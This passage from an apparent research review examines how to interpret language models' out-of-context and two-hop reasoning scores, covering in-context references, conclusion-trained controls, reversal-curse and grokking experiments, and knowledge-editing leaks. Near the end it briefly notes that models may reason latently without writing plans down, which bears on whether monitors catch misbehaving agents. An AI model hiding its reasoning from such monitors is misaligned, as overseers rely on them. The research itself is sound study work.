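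In the experiments, even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions about as well as the test could measure. The larger models were mainly better at acting on them. This fits the in-context result, since acting on a description takes some skill at the task itself. If a future model could exploit a description of a safety test only when the description was in its prompt, predicting the risk would mean tracking how well models retrieve and act on what they saw in training.

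The two tests weren't closely matched. The in-context prompt gave the instruction without linking it to Pangolin, so the model didn't have to connect a name with a task. The mismatch is greater in the harder version, where a model working from memory also has to connect Latent with Pangolin. Some of the gap may therefore come from steps that the in-context test left out.

Averaging the recovered share over seven tasks can also hide which tasks the model fails. With paraphrases and demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model gave Quokka's sentence every time and the right antonym about 70% of the time, but it never answered Pangolin's questions in German.

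Berglund and colleagues also used in-context scores to choose tasks for a replication. They tested a GPT-3 model on tasks from a public collection with the instructions in the prompt, dropped the low-scoring ones and kept the best remaining task from each category. Ten tasks were left after they checked for inputs that gave the task away. Larger models again did better from memory. This screening keeps *C* well above the floor, at least for the GPT-3 model.

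### One couple among eleven

As an in-context reference for the spouse experiment, Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the facts in the prompt, with no fine-tuning. They included the facts about ten other triplets along with the target's, so that the model couldn't answer correctly just by copying the only city. For each question, they drew the ten other triplets at random and shuffled the order of the facts.

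They also made a harder version of their test with both facts in one training document, by putting facts about 3 or 10 other triplets between the two.

| Where the model met the two facts | Distractor triplets | Accuracy without chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training documents | None | Chance level |
| Same training document | None | Above zero |
| Same training document | 3 | Lower, but above chance |
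| Same training document | 10 | Chance level, though the loss was better than chance |
| Prompt | 10 | Above zero |

The contrast between the first and last rows suggests that the models trained on separate documents failed because of how they stored or retrieved the facts, not because they can't answer two-hop questions. Here *W* is at the floor, so the recovered share is zero for any reference score *C* that is clearly above its own floor.

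The prompt contains up to eleven cities, so a model that picks one of them at random will be right about 9% of the time. For the fine-tuned Llama model, the researchers allowed only cities from the 243 test triplets as answers. If all of those cities are different, picking one at random succeeds only 0.4% of the time. The reference score has to be above 9%, not just above 0.4%, to show any reasoning.

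The last two rows are the closest match, since in both the facts appeared alongside those of ten other couples. The training documents still always gave the two facts in logical order, while the prompt mixed them up, so the fine-tuned model failed even with the more helpful order. Balesni and colleagues suggest that two facts are easier to combine when they are in the prompt because the model's attention layers can reach both at once, without looking either up in the weights.

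### The same documents in the prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, and asked the same questions in both cases. They scored answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to several options, which they did not show it. In both tests, the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

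| Dataset | Training data | Test | Uniform chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | 3,600 examples that link names to descriptions | Pick the right name for a description, against three wrong ones | 25% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each with ten different openings | Choose "less" or "more" when the two names swap places | 50% |
| Nonsense syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" | Pick what follows about troff and yomp from six statements | 17% |
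| Nonsense hierarchy | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories | Reverse a fact, combine facts or work out the properties of a category | Depends on the options |

The celebrity dataset comes from earlier work on the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions about "B is A". For one group of celebrities, the training data always gave the name before the description, and the test asked for these names. With the whole dataset in its prompt, Gemini got nearly every question right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, although guessing would have scored 25%.

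If we round these scores to 100% and 0%, the recovered share with a floor of 25% is −25/75, or −33%. The share is negative because the fine-tuned model always preferred names from a second group of celebrities, whatever the description. The training data described that group in both orders, so the model had often predicted their names after a description. A shuffled-prompt baseline would also be close to 0%, and using it as the floor would give a share of about zero.

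The advantage of prompting was smaller on the nonsense comparisons. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that invented words made a long prompt harder to use. To test this, they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. The score with the facts in the prompt fell significantly, although the logical task was the same. The in-context reference therefore depends on wording as well as reasoning, and invented names can make *C* too low.

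On the syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance but much worse than prompting. Some of its correct answers may not have involved logic. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might produce "All X include Z" because it associates the words, and the same association would lead it to a wrong answer if "some" replaced "all".

The nonsense hierarchy produced a more mixed result. Lampinen and colleagues took real facts about animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". On rephrased facts, prompting did slightly better than fine-tuning, and its advantage was larger on reversals and syllogisms. But fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversals, which they had not done with the celebrities. When facts are connected, a model can reach the same answer through other facts. For example, a model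 that has learned that birds include eagles may get from eagles to birds through the fact that eagles have wings.

Putting the facts in the prompt hardly helped when the training data gave only one fact about a category, the larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer the rest. If the model does little better with the facts in the prompt, a low score after fine-tuning can't be attributed to memory alone. The recovered share is also least reliable in this case.

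The data were not always fully matched either. For the largest datasets, the researchers put a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents had some repetition and the model did worse with longer prompts. A fact that appeared in only one document would have been missing from the prompt seven times out of eight. This would lower *C* and make fine-tuning look better by comparison.

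Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 models, which are now old, but newer models also do worse from memory than with the facts in the prompt. In Detkov and colleagues' 2026 test, the open models that made no mistakes with the facts in the prompt scored 37–64% from memory, which is also their recovered share if the floor is zero. The test used facts from the models' original training, so it doesn't show how well the same models would use facts from fine-tuning.

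### Letting the model draw the conclusions first

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's success with facts in the prompt to improve its training data. They prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset, singled out one document, and asked for everything that followed from that document in light of the others. They then fine-tuned the model on the original data and the generated text together.

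On the celebrity test, this raised the fine-tuned model from almost zero to about the level of prompting. It also helped on the other datasets. On many of the hierarchy tests, the model did better than it had with the original documents in the prompt. It even helped on questions that only rephrased a training fact.

This result shows that the weights can store the conclusions and that the fine-tuned model can give them in the format of the test. The earlier difficulty was in reaching those conclusions from the original documents. The result doesn't show that the fine-tuned model became better at out-of-context reasoning, because a language model had already drawn many of the conclusions with the facts in its prompt, and the new training documents could state them outright.

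### When fine-tuning beats the prompt

In *Connecting the Dots*, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on all five tasks. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 training examples, chosen for their relevance to the question, in GPT-3.5's prompt and didn't let the model write out its reasoning. Prompting essentially failed on the tasks with hidden cities, coins and hidden variables, but it beat the baselines on the two function tasks.

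The recovered share is useless here. Fine-tuned models named the hidden city 56% of the time, compared with a floor of at most 20%. If the floor and the prompted score are both 20%, the formula divides by zero, even though fine-tuning clearly worked.

Because prompting failed, Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the tasks must be hard, so the fine-tuned models probably didn't solve them by matching simple patterns. They also thought it unlikely that a fine-tuned model identifies City 50337 only when asked about it, by recalling the distances it memorized. A model that can't identify the city with the examples in its prompt would probably struggle to do so from memory. The fine-tuned model is more likely to have learned the city's identity during training.

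The most obvious objection is that fine-tuning had far more data, with up to 32,000 relevant examples in the hidden-variable task and about 5,000 for each city. The 200 examples in the prompt are less than 1% of the first number and 4% of the second. The researchers reply that going from 10 to 200 examples made little or no difference. This is reasonable evidence that a slightly longer prompt wouldn't have helped, but it doesn't show what would happen with 5,000 examples.

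On some tasks, however, the prompt already contained enough information. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.8, and each example shows one flip. Someone who picks the value nearer to the share of heads will be right about 65% of the time after 10 flips and about 95% of the time after 200. A person with a map could find the rough location of a hidden city from three or four distances. A model that gains nothing from the extra examples has enough information but fails to process it before it answers.

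Fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because it adjusts the weights over thousands of updates, each of which can move the model a little closer to the right city. A model given the examples in its prompt has to work out the answer all at once. This difference is the main reason the in-context reference isn't always an upper bound. GPT-3.5 might have done much better if it had been free to reason aloud about the examples in its prompt, but Treutlein and colleagues left that test for future work.

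They also acknowledge that they chose the tasks to demonstrate learning from fine-tuning and made no special effort to improve the prompts. GPT-3.5 was also a weak model for this comparison, and in preliminary tests GPT-4 did better with prompting on every task. The results show that fine-tuning can beat prompting, but not how often this happens or whether it would still happen on these tasks with a current model.

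Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar effect of the number of examples when they taught Gemini a made-up procedure that resembled taking a derivative, except that, for instance, sin became "meep" and *b*ˣ became *x*ᵇ. Prompting did better with few examples but changed little as the number grew, while fine-tuning improved steadily. A comparison at a single number of examples could therefore favour either method, so plotting both scores over a range is more informative.

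Model size also matters. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some of the hierarchy tests, including syllogisms. A weak model may be unable to find the facts it needs in a long prompt, in which case the reference measures its ability to find them more than its ability to reason.

### Giving a model the facts it recalled

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the model produces the facts itself. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can answer either immediately or after a written chain of thought. Most of the questions asked for a single fact and needed no multi-step reasoning, but the model still did better when it could reason first.

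To find out why, they used another model to extract the facts from each chain of thought. They removed any that repeated the question or gave either the correct answer or Gemini's original answer. They then asked Gemini the question again with its reasoning switched off and the remaining facts in the prompt.

Researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it gave a wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. When the researchers put that list in the prompt but left out the model's statement about the tenth king, it answered correctly with reasoning switched off.

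Across two sets of 1,000 questions, the extracted facts recovered most of the gain from reasoning. The measure was the chance that at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct. Because the facts came from the model, this method avoids a weakness of the ordinary in-context reference, where the prompt may supply something that fine-tuning never taught. The model could produce the facts but didn't make full use of them when it had to answer immediately.

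To check whether extra text helps regardless of its content, Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the chain of thought with "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other, although the text contained no facts. They therefore compared the extracted facts with meaningless text of similar length, and the facts did considerably better. Ordinary in-context references need the same control, because a longer prompt also gives the model more text to process before it answers. The floor for *C* should come from a prompt of equal length that contains irrelevant facts.

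The filter removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list, for example as one of several candidates, so some of the gain may come from choosing among the names in the prompt. The recalled facts can also be wrong. On the first set of questions, the model's final answer was correct in 41.4% of cases where all the facts in its chain of thought were true, and in 26.4% where at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

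## What does a model trained directly on the conclusion show?

Putting the facts in the prompt means that a model still has to reason but doesn't have to recall them. Researchers can also train a model on the conclusion itself, so that it only has to recall the answer. In the spouse experiment, they would train this model on documents stating that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, then give it the same test as the model trained on the premises.

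If a model trained directly on the conclusion fails, something is wrong with the training or the test, so a failure by the premise-trained model is little evidence that it can't reason. If the conclusion-trained model succeeds, its memorized answers can be compared with answers that another model may have inferred. Its score also shows how much a model's score can rise when conclusions are accidentally included in the training data.

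### Training in the same order as the question

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on documents about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Lampinen and colleagues later reused these celebrities. For 30 celebrities, every document gave the name before the description, and for another 30, the description came first. The researchers assigned the celebrities to these groups at random, trained the model on 30 wordings of each fact, and tested it with wordings it had not seen.

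Suppose a question gives a celebrity's description and asks for the name. If the name always came first in training, the model has to infer the answer by reversing the fact. A model that saw the description first was trained on the fact in the same order as the question, so this condition serves as the comparison with a model trained directly on the conclusion.

| Order in training | Asked for the name | Asked for the description |
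|---|---|---|
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name first | 0.0% | 50.0% |

The fairest comparison is within a column, because the type of question and answer stays the same. When asked for names, the model got 96.7% right after training in the same order as the question and 0% after training in the reverse order. So the new wordings, the number of training documents and the marking can't explain the failure. Comparing the two scores for the name-first celebrities would give a gap of only 50 points, partly because a description is harder than a name to reproduce word for word.

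The same-order score doesn't rule out a bias towards the description-first names, like the one the newer Gemini 1.5 showed on this dataset. Such a bias could hide some knowledge of the other names. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one, in three training runs for each of four sizes of GPT-3. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, and in 11 the correct name was slightly less probable on average.

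A third group of 30 celebrities appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to teach the model that facts can be reversed. The researchers didn't test the model on this group. Doing so would have shown how the model scores on conclusions it was trained on directly when the celebrities' names also appeared first in training, and whether the two orders interfere with each other.

### Why a high score sets no limit

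The 96.7% shows that the model can store a conclusion and give it in the test. It doesn't establish the most a model could achieve by learning from premises, because a model can memorize a conclusion whether or not it follows from them. If researchers replaced every birthplace in the conclusions with a random city, a model could memorize the new answers just as well, although nobody could infer them from the premises. A high score therefore doesn't show that the premises contain enough information, or that the model can combine them.

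A model trained on the premises can also do better than one trained on the conclusion. If the conclusion appears in only a few wordings and the premises in hundreds, the model trained on the conclusion may fail on new wordings. A premise can also support many conclusions. A model that learns who Russ's spouse is could use this to answer questions about the spouse's birthplace, job and parents, while a model that memorizes only the spouse's birthplace can answer just the first.

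When both models give the right birthplace, researchers can try to tell them apart by rewording the question, asking for something else that follows from the same premises, or training in a correction to one premise and checking whether the conclusion changes. A model that works out its answer from the premises should change it after the correction, while one that memorized the conclusion should not. However, a model that drew the conclusion during training and stored it may behave like the one that memorized it.

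### Trained conclusions beside new ones

Another approach is to train a single model on some conclusions and test it on others of the same kind. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) did this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* with small models trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data.

The data contain no ordinary words. In the main experiment, 2,000 invented entities each have 20 links to other entities, which gives 40,000 single facts. In a two-hop conclusion, *a* leads to *b* by one relation and *b* leads to *c* by another. The model sees *a* and the two relations, but not the bridge entity *b*, and has to give *c*.

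1. The researchers set aside 5% of the single facts, or 2,000, and used the other 38,000 to build conclusions.
2. They trained the model on all 40,000 single facts and on 273,600 of the conclusions. Each usable fact leads on to about 19 others, so there are roughly 722,000 possible conclusions, and the model trained on about 38% of them.
3. They tested it on new conclusions from the 38,000 facts, and on conclusions built only from the 2,000 facts that they had set aside.

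| Test questions | When the model first fits its training data | After about 50 times as much training |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions from training | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| New conclusions from the 38,000 facts | At most 9.2% | Nearly 100% |
| Conclusions from the 2,000 facts set aside | 0% | 0% |

After about 14,000 training steps, the model got every fact and almost every trained conclusion right, but only 9.2% of the new conclusions. This is roughly what memorization looks like, although 9.2% is far above the 0.05% expected from choosing at random among 2,000 entities. The model's later improvement on new conclusions is known as grokking.

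The score on trained conclusions stayed above 99% throughout, so it did not reveal the change. Wang and colleagues detected it by running the model on a question, replacing the internal state that should hold the bridge entity with the state from a different question, and checking whether the answer changed. Early in training the replacement had little effect, which suggests that the model went straight from the question to a memorized answer. Later the effect was much larger. A conclusion-trained model is therefore a good example of memorization only early in training, because it may start to reason if it trains on enough conclusions for long enough.

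The researchers explain the change by how much the model has to store. To memorize everything, it must store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 conclusions, a total of 313,600 items. To reason, it must store the single facts in its lower layers and another copy of those used as second steps in its upper layers, a total of fewer than 80,000 items. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores less in the long run. As expected, a stronger penalty made the change happen sooner.

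Training on more conclusions per fact also helped. With 18 per fact, the model got 96.7% of the new conclusions right before it had finished fitting its training data. But that meant training on about 95% of all possible conclusions, which left few new ones.

Researchers disagree about whether the early model uses a different route. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that models follow the same reasoning path before and after grokking on data like their training data, and describes grokking as fitting memorized facts into an existing structure. However, its models share weights between layers, so both results may be right.

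### Held-out conclusions that don't need the premises

A model can get a new conclusion right without having trained on its premises. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with a model trained only on two-hop conclusions and no single facts. The model still learned to answer new two-hop questions, though it took much longer.

This is possible because the conclusions carry information about the facts behind them. Suppose "Russ's spouse" and "Ana's teacher" are both Hay. Any question about the birthplace, job or parents of Russ's spouse then has the same answer as that question about Ana's teacher. A model trained on enough of these answers can treat the two phrases as referring to the same person, and answer a question about one using an answer it has seen only for the other.

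Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model to compare attributes such as age. For some entities, they left out the attribute's value and gave only some comparisons with entities whose values the model knew. When the model then compared two entities whose values were both missing, it was right 99.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. It had worked out most of the missing values, which serve as premises, from the comparisons, which serve as conclusions.

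A high score on held-out conclusions doesn't show that the model used the single facts it was trained on. A test of this needs facts that appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a conclusion. Ye and colleagues found that the second fact matters most. They chose certain facts and removed every training conclusion that used them as the second step. The model then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second step, even if it had trained on conclusions that used them as the first. Its answers to other questions didn't get worse.

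*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations on a dataset the same size as the one in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. It also tested a looped model, which passes its input twice through the same four layers instead of once through eight different ones.

| First fact | Second fact | Test questions | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
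| Used in trained conclusions | Used in trained conclusions | 3,000 | Perfect | 100% |
| Seen only on its own | Used in trained conclusions | 3,000 | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Used in trained conclusions | Seen only on its own | 3,000 | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | 1,987 | Near chance | 84% |

If researchers had mixed these questions into one test, the standard model's score would have depended mainly on how many questions came from each row. The questions in the last row come closest to testing learning from premises alone, since neither fact appears in any conclusion used in training.

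The looped model reaches 84%, so the standard model's failure in that row doesn't come from the data. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to where the model stores facts. When a fact appears only on its own, a model can learn it in the lower layers and use the upper layers only to turn the result into an answer. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up the second fact, which they have never learned to do for a fact like this. The looped model uses the same layers in both passes, so one stored copy of the fact can serve either step.

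They have evidence for this besides the looped model's score. They trained only the upper layers of a standard model on the set-aside facts, giving these layers internal states as input instead of words. The training included no two-hop questions, yet the model became much better at the two-hop questions it had failed.

The looped models did less well on natural-language questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. In the last row, they scored 66% with a GPT-style design and 62% with a Llama-style one. These are small models trained for the purpose, so the scores don't carry over to the large commercial models that most out-of-context experiments use. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) extends the same kind of split to chains of more than two facts and also tests whether models can handle greater depth.

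### What worked examples teach

Researchers often deliberately include some conclusions in the training data. In the spouse experiment, the 450 demonstrated triplets provided 13,500 examples of a two-hop question with an immediate answer, so the models had much practice replying with only a city. An unfamiliar format is therefore unlikely to explain their chance-level scores on the other triplets.

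However, the training data had far fewer examples of combining facts, relative to the number of single facts, than Wang and colleagues' did. It had 1,386 single facts and 450 conclusions, or about one conclusion for every three facts, compared with 7.2 conclusions for each usable fact in the main from-scratch experiment. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio may have been too low to push the models to learn a general procedure. The trained conclusions also never used a fact about a tested triplet, so the test questions belong in the last row of the table above. A standard model trained from scratch also fails on such questions, even with many more examples.

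In another test of the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about a favourite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web". They trained one LLaMA-1 model on instructions that put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer") and another on instructions that put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). They also gave both models 1,000 of the pairs as worked examples in training, written as ordinary questions and answers, and tested them on the other 100.

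The models got more than 80% of the test questions right when their instructions put the question first, but less than 7% when the answer came first. Both groups had seen 1,000 examples in exactly the format of the test, so the format can't explain the difference. Even the 7% may overstate what the answer-first models learned from their instructions, because the answers were related in meaning to the questions and a model could sometimes be right by picking a suitable answer from training.

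A model that succeeds after training on examples may have learned more from them than the format. Training a missing-premise control on the same examples would show how much of the score is due to that training.

### When the answer is already in the training text

Researchers can train a model on a conclusion without meaning to. The clearest example is Shi's experiment on replacing known facts. Shi divides the test questions by whether the answer is the new word that the model was trained to say.

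Suppose a model learns that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. If the question asks for the official language of her country, Latvia is only the bridge entity, and the correct answer is "Latvian". Shi's fine-tuned model answered "Latvia". Now suppose a model learns that the capital of France is Lyon and has to name the capital of the country where Monet was born. This question also has two steps, but its answer, Lyon, is the word the model was just trained to produce.

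Plain fine-tuning scored 81–89% when the answer was the newly trained word and about 30% when that word was only the bridge entity. In one test set for Qwen2.5-7B, the answer was the new word in 241 of 300 questions. Taking 81% and 30% as the two scores,

mixed score = (241 × 0.81 + 59 × 0.30) / 300 = 0.71

This matches the 71% that Shi reports for the whole set. The model fails on about 70% of the questions that require a further step from the new word, but someone who saw only the overall figure would conclude that it can usually reason with its new facts.

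The mixed score also can't show what kind of improvement a new method brings. The last three rows of this table are invented.

| Model | Answer is the new word (241) | New word is the bridge (59) | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 81% | 30% | 71% |
| Repeats new words more reliably | 88% | 30% | 77% |
| Reasons from new words twice as well | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| Always gives the new word and never reasons | 100% | 0% | 80% |

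The model in the last row does best, although it has learned only to repeat a word. (Where a question involves two new facts, it would have to choose the right one.) The real models had a similar tendency. On the bridge questions, 25–56% of the errors from plain fine-tuning and from a method called CaKE were the new word itself.

CaKE adds synthetic reasoning data, in which a separate language model writes practice questions for each new fact to teach the edited model to use it. Across three models, this raised the mixed score from 67–71% to 73–75%. But on 213 questions where the new word was only the bridge, CaKE scored 27–34%, compared with 30% for plain fine-tuning. Shi found that all of CaKE's gains came from questions whose answers were already in its training text. On a second collection of questions, both methods again scored around 30% on the bridge questions. On the others, of which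 there were only 25 to 40 for each model, CaKE scored 80–100% and plain fine-tuning 76–80%.

Even the 213 bridge questions were not completely clean. For 31 of them, the answer appeared somewhere in the training text by accident, for example in a phrase such as "which Asian country". Without these questions, plain fine-tuning fell from 30% to 20–22%. For Qwen2.5, the score on the 31 questions must have been about

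(213 × 0.30 − 182 × 0.21) / 31 = 0.83

or 83%, which is in the same range as the questions whose answer was the new word. The 31 questions weren't much easier in themselves, because removing them hardly changed how well the original models did with the original facts. So a leak in 15% of the questions supplied about a third of the correct answers.

Shi uses this division to argue for a new training method. The results come from a recent single-author preprint and still need independent confirmation. The training also probably encouraged repetition, because each edited case had its own set of added weights and 40 passes through a few sentences. A model that learns thousands of facts at once may be less likely to repeat any one of them. Researchers can still easily search the training text for each test answer and report separate scores for answers that do and don't appear there, whatever they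 think of the proposed method.

In the same experiments, AlphaEdit scored higher on bridge questions than on the others. This method changes the weights that a model uses when it processes the name of a fact's subject. When only the first fact in a two-hop question was new, that fact's subject appeared in the question, and AlphaEdit scored 30–58%. When only the second fact was new, its subject was the unnamed bridge entity, and AlphaEdit scored 6–12%, even though the answer was the word it had just trained the model to produce. Treating 6–12% as the upper limit for learning from premises would have ruled out the higher scores.

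## When a model fails, could it have passed?

A chance-level score is hard to interpret because almost any fault in an experiment can produce one. The training may have been too short, the question confusing or the grader too strict. A positive control is a version of the test that the model should pass if the experiment works. If the model passes it, researchers can rule out any fault that would have affected both versions. If the model fails it too, they can't draw any particular conclusion from the original failure.

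A model trained directly on the conclusion is one positive control, but it only has to recall an answer. To find out why a model can't combine two facts, researchers need versions of the task that involve both facts but remove one possible obstacle at a time. Balesni and colleagues ran several of these alongside their main spouse experiment, in which all four models scored at chance.

| Version of the test | Result | What a failure would suggest |
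|---|---|---|
| Each fact on its own | Near-perfect recall | The model has not learned the facts |
| Two-hop question with chain of thought | Good accuracy | The model can't find the facts it needs, or misunderstands the question |
| Immediate answer, both facts in one training document | Above chance | The model can't give this kind of answer immediately, even when the facts are easy to link |
| Immediate answer, one invented fact and one real fact | About 20% | A single fine-tuned fact is enough to block the combination |
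| Immediate answer, two real facts | Varies widely with the model and topic | The model may be unable to combine any facts without writing them down |

### Does the model know the facts?

Balesni and colleagues measured recall by asking the same questions the models had trained on. A model could pass by memorizing each question with its answer, without being able to use the fact in any other sentence. A stricter check would leave a few of the 30 wordings out of training and test only on those.

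The chain-of-thought test partly makes up for this. The training data contained no two-hop questions for the 243 test triplets, so the model had to write that Russ's spouse, Hay, was born in Showing without ever having seen that sentence. All four models did well, although GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service is less effective at teaching new facts to GPT-4o.

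A model can also fail with chain of thought because its training data had no examples of it. When the researchers removed the worked chains of thought from Llama 3 8B's training data, the model recalled single facts as well as before but did much worse on two-hop questions with chain of thought. Without chain of thought, it stayed at chance whichever examples the training data included. If the researchers had trained it only on single facts, it would have scored poorly even with chain of thought, and they could not have attributed the chance-level score to the missing reasoning steps.

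Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, show why researchers should repeat the recall check in every condition. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some people, the training text also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. For the rest, it contained only single facts. The models recalled 97% of the single facts about this second group but correctly answered only 1–2% of the two-hop questions about them.

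The researchers tried nine ways of adding combined facts about the first group, and none raised the two-hop score for the second group. But in some versions, recall of single facts about the second group fell as low as 37%, probably because the added text left less room for their biographies. Those versions are poor evidence about reasoning, because a model that has lost most of the facts can't be expected to combine them. The conclusion still holds because a similar model with a Llama-style design kept 99% recall in one version but scored 1% on two-hop questions.

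### Both facts in one document

When each training document contained both facts about a couple, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the held-out two-hop questions immediately. This amount of training is therefore enough to teach the model to give the right city in the required format.

This is weaker evidence that the model combined the facts, because training on such documents can link "Russ" directly to "Showing", as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried several variations on the documents, which help to test this objection.

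One test separated the two facts with details about the couple's heights and love of climbing, and accuracy hardly changed. But Showing was still the only city in the document, so a model that had learned a direct link to it could have kept its accuracy as easily as one that combined the facts.

The documents that also described other couples are more informative. If the same four couples always share a document, a model that has learned only which names appear together can't tell the correct city from the other three, so it will be right at most 25% of the time. With eleven couples, this limit falls to 9%. Accuracy did fall as the researchers added couples, which is what we would expect if the model relied on a direct link, but a model that combines facts might also learn less from a crowded document.

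With ten other couples, accuracy was at chance but the loss was still better than chance, which Balesni and colleagues take as a sign of some two-hop reasoning. A direct link could also explain this. If there are 243 different cities, a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of ln 243, or about 5.5. A model that has learned only which eleven cities appear in Russ's documents, and divides its probability evenly among them, has a loss of ln 11, or about 2.4, without having learned anything about Hay. And if the other couples changed from one wording to the next, Russ would still appear with Showing more often than with any other city.

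A cleaner version would always put the same two couples in a document and vary the order of their facts. Russ would then appear with Showing exactly as often as with the other couple's city. A direct link between Russ and a city would pick the right city half the time, so a model that did clearly better would have to be using Hay.

However, Karmim and colleagues found that putting the names together isn't always enough. Some of their added documents named the person, the bridge entity and the answer, but models trained on these alone scored only 2% on two-hop questions about the same people. Documents that left out the bridge entity, and so stated the conclusion directly, raised the score to 54% or more. The models may simply have remembered those conclusions. These models were also much smaller than Llama 3 8B, so a direct link remains a plausible explanation for Llama's success.

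### One invented fact and one real one

The next version of the test avoids shared documents. Balesni and colleagues made 17 datasets of about 20 facts, each fact linking an invented person to a real thing. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one dataset at a time and asked about the real things without naming them, for example when Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language was released. To answer, the model had to get her favourite language from fine-tuning and the release date from its original training.

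Across 63 types of question, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions immediately. A model that doesn't know when Scala was released can only guess at a two-hop question that depends on that date, so the most we could expect is about 65%, not 100%.

Some of the 20% could also be guesses. A model that has never heard of Nadia can still guess that her favourite language is object-oriented. Balesni and colleagues argue that shortcuts can't explain the result, and the model's loss was well below the permuted-answer baseline. But they don't give the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

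Shi reran the test with 18 datasets and 1,380 questions and did measure this.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Real thing named in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 17% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9% | 11% | 66% |

If the first column is the floor and the last is the reference, Llama recovered (17 − 8) / (67 − 8), or about 15%, of the possible gain, and Qwen recovered about 4%. Shi credits ordinary fine-tuning with about a quarter of what Llama could do, but without subtracting the floor. Llama, at least, did combine some facts, but the models did so much less often than scores of 17% and 20% suggest.

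### From a curse to a set of lessons

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) first published the spouse experiment as *The Two-Hop Curse*, and claimed in the subtitle that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. They already knew that models could combine facts that appeared together in training or in the prompt, so their claim was about facts learned separately.

The revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, still reports that models completely fail to combine separate invented facts, but describes language models as "undeniably capable" of two-hop reasoning without chain of thought. The half-natural test is the main reason for this change. Llama learned Nadia's favourite language and Scala's release date from different documents, and even at different stages of training, yet sometimes combined them. The original failure therefore could not be generalized to all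 separately learned facts.

The new title refers to two mistakes. Researchers may mistake a memorized answer for reasoning, or a failure in an artificial experiment for a limit on what models can do. The second mistake matters for safety because overseers might wrongly assume that a model has to write down any complicated plan. Balesni and colleagues now think it would be misleading to base that assumption on their results with invented facts. They suggest testing directly whether monitors catch agents that misbehave.

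They don't know why one real fact makes such a difference. If fine-tuning always stored facts in an unusable form, models should have failed the half-natural test too. Preliminary experiments ruled out explanations based on the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases.

One possible explanation comes from the experiments by Ye and colleagues, whose models, trained from scratch, could use a fact as the second step only if it had already served as a second step in training. Ordinary text mentions Scala in many roles, including in sentences that describe it without naming it, while nothing in the fine-tuning data requires a model to look up Hay's birthplace from a description of Hay. Karmim and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since no combined fact in their training text involved anyone from the second group.

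Reversing the order, with a real first fact and an invented second one, would be an unreliable check. The answer would be a word the model had just been trained to produce, and Shi's models often repeated such words without reasoning.

### How well does the model combine its own facts?

Before teaching a model that Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, Shi tested it on the same two-hop question with her real country. This keeps the question and the type of bridge entity the same and changes only where the first fact comes from. The table shows the scores on the 213 questions in which the new word serves only as the bridge.

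| Model | Its own facts | After fine-tuning | Its own facts, strict | After fine-tuning, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 35% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 30% | 11% |
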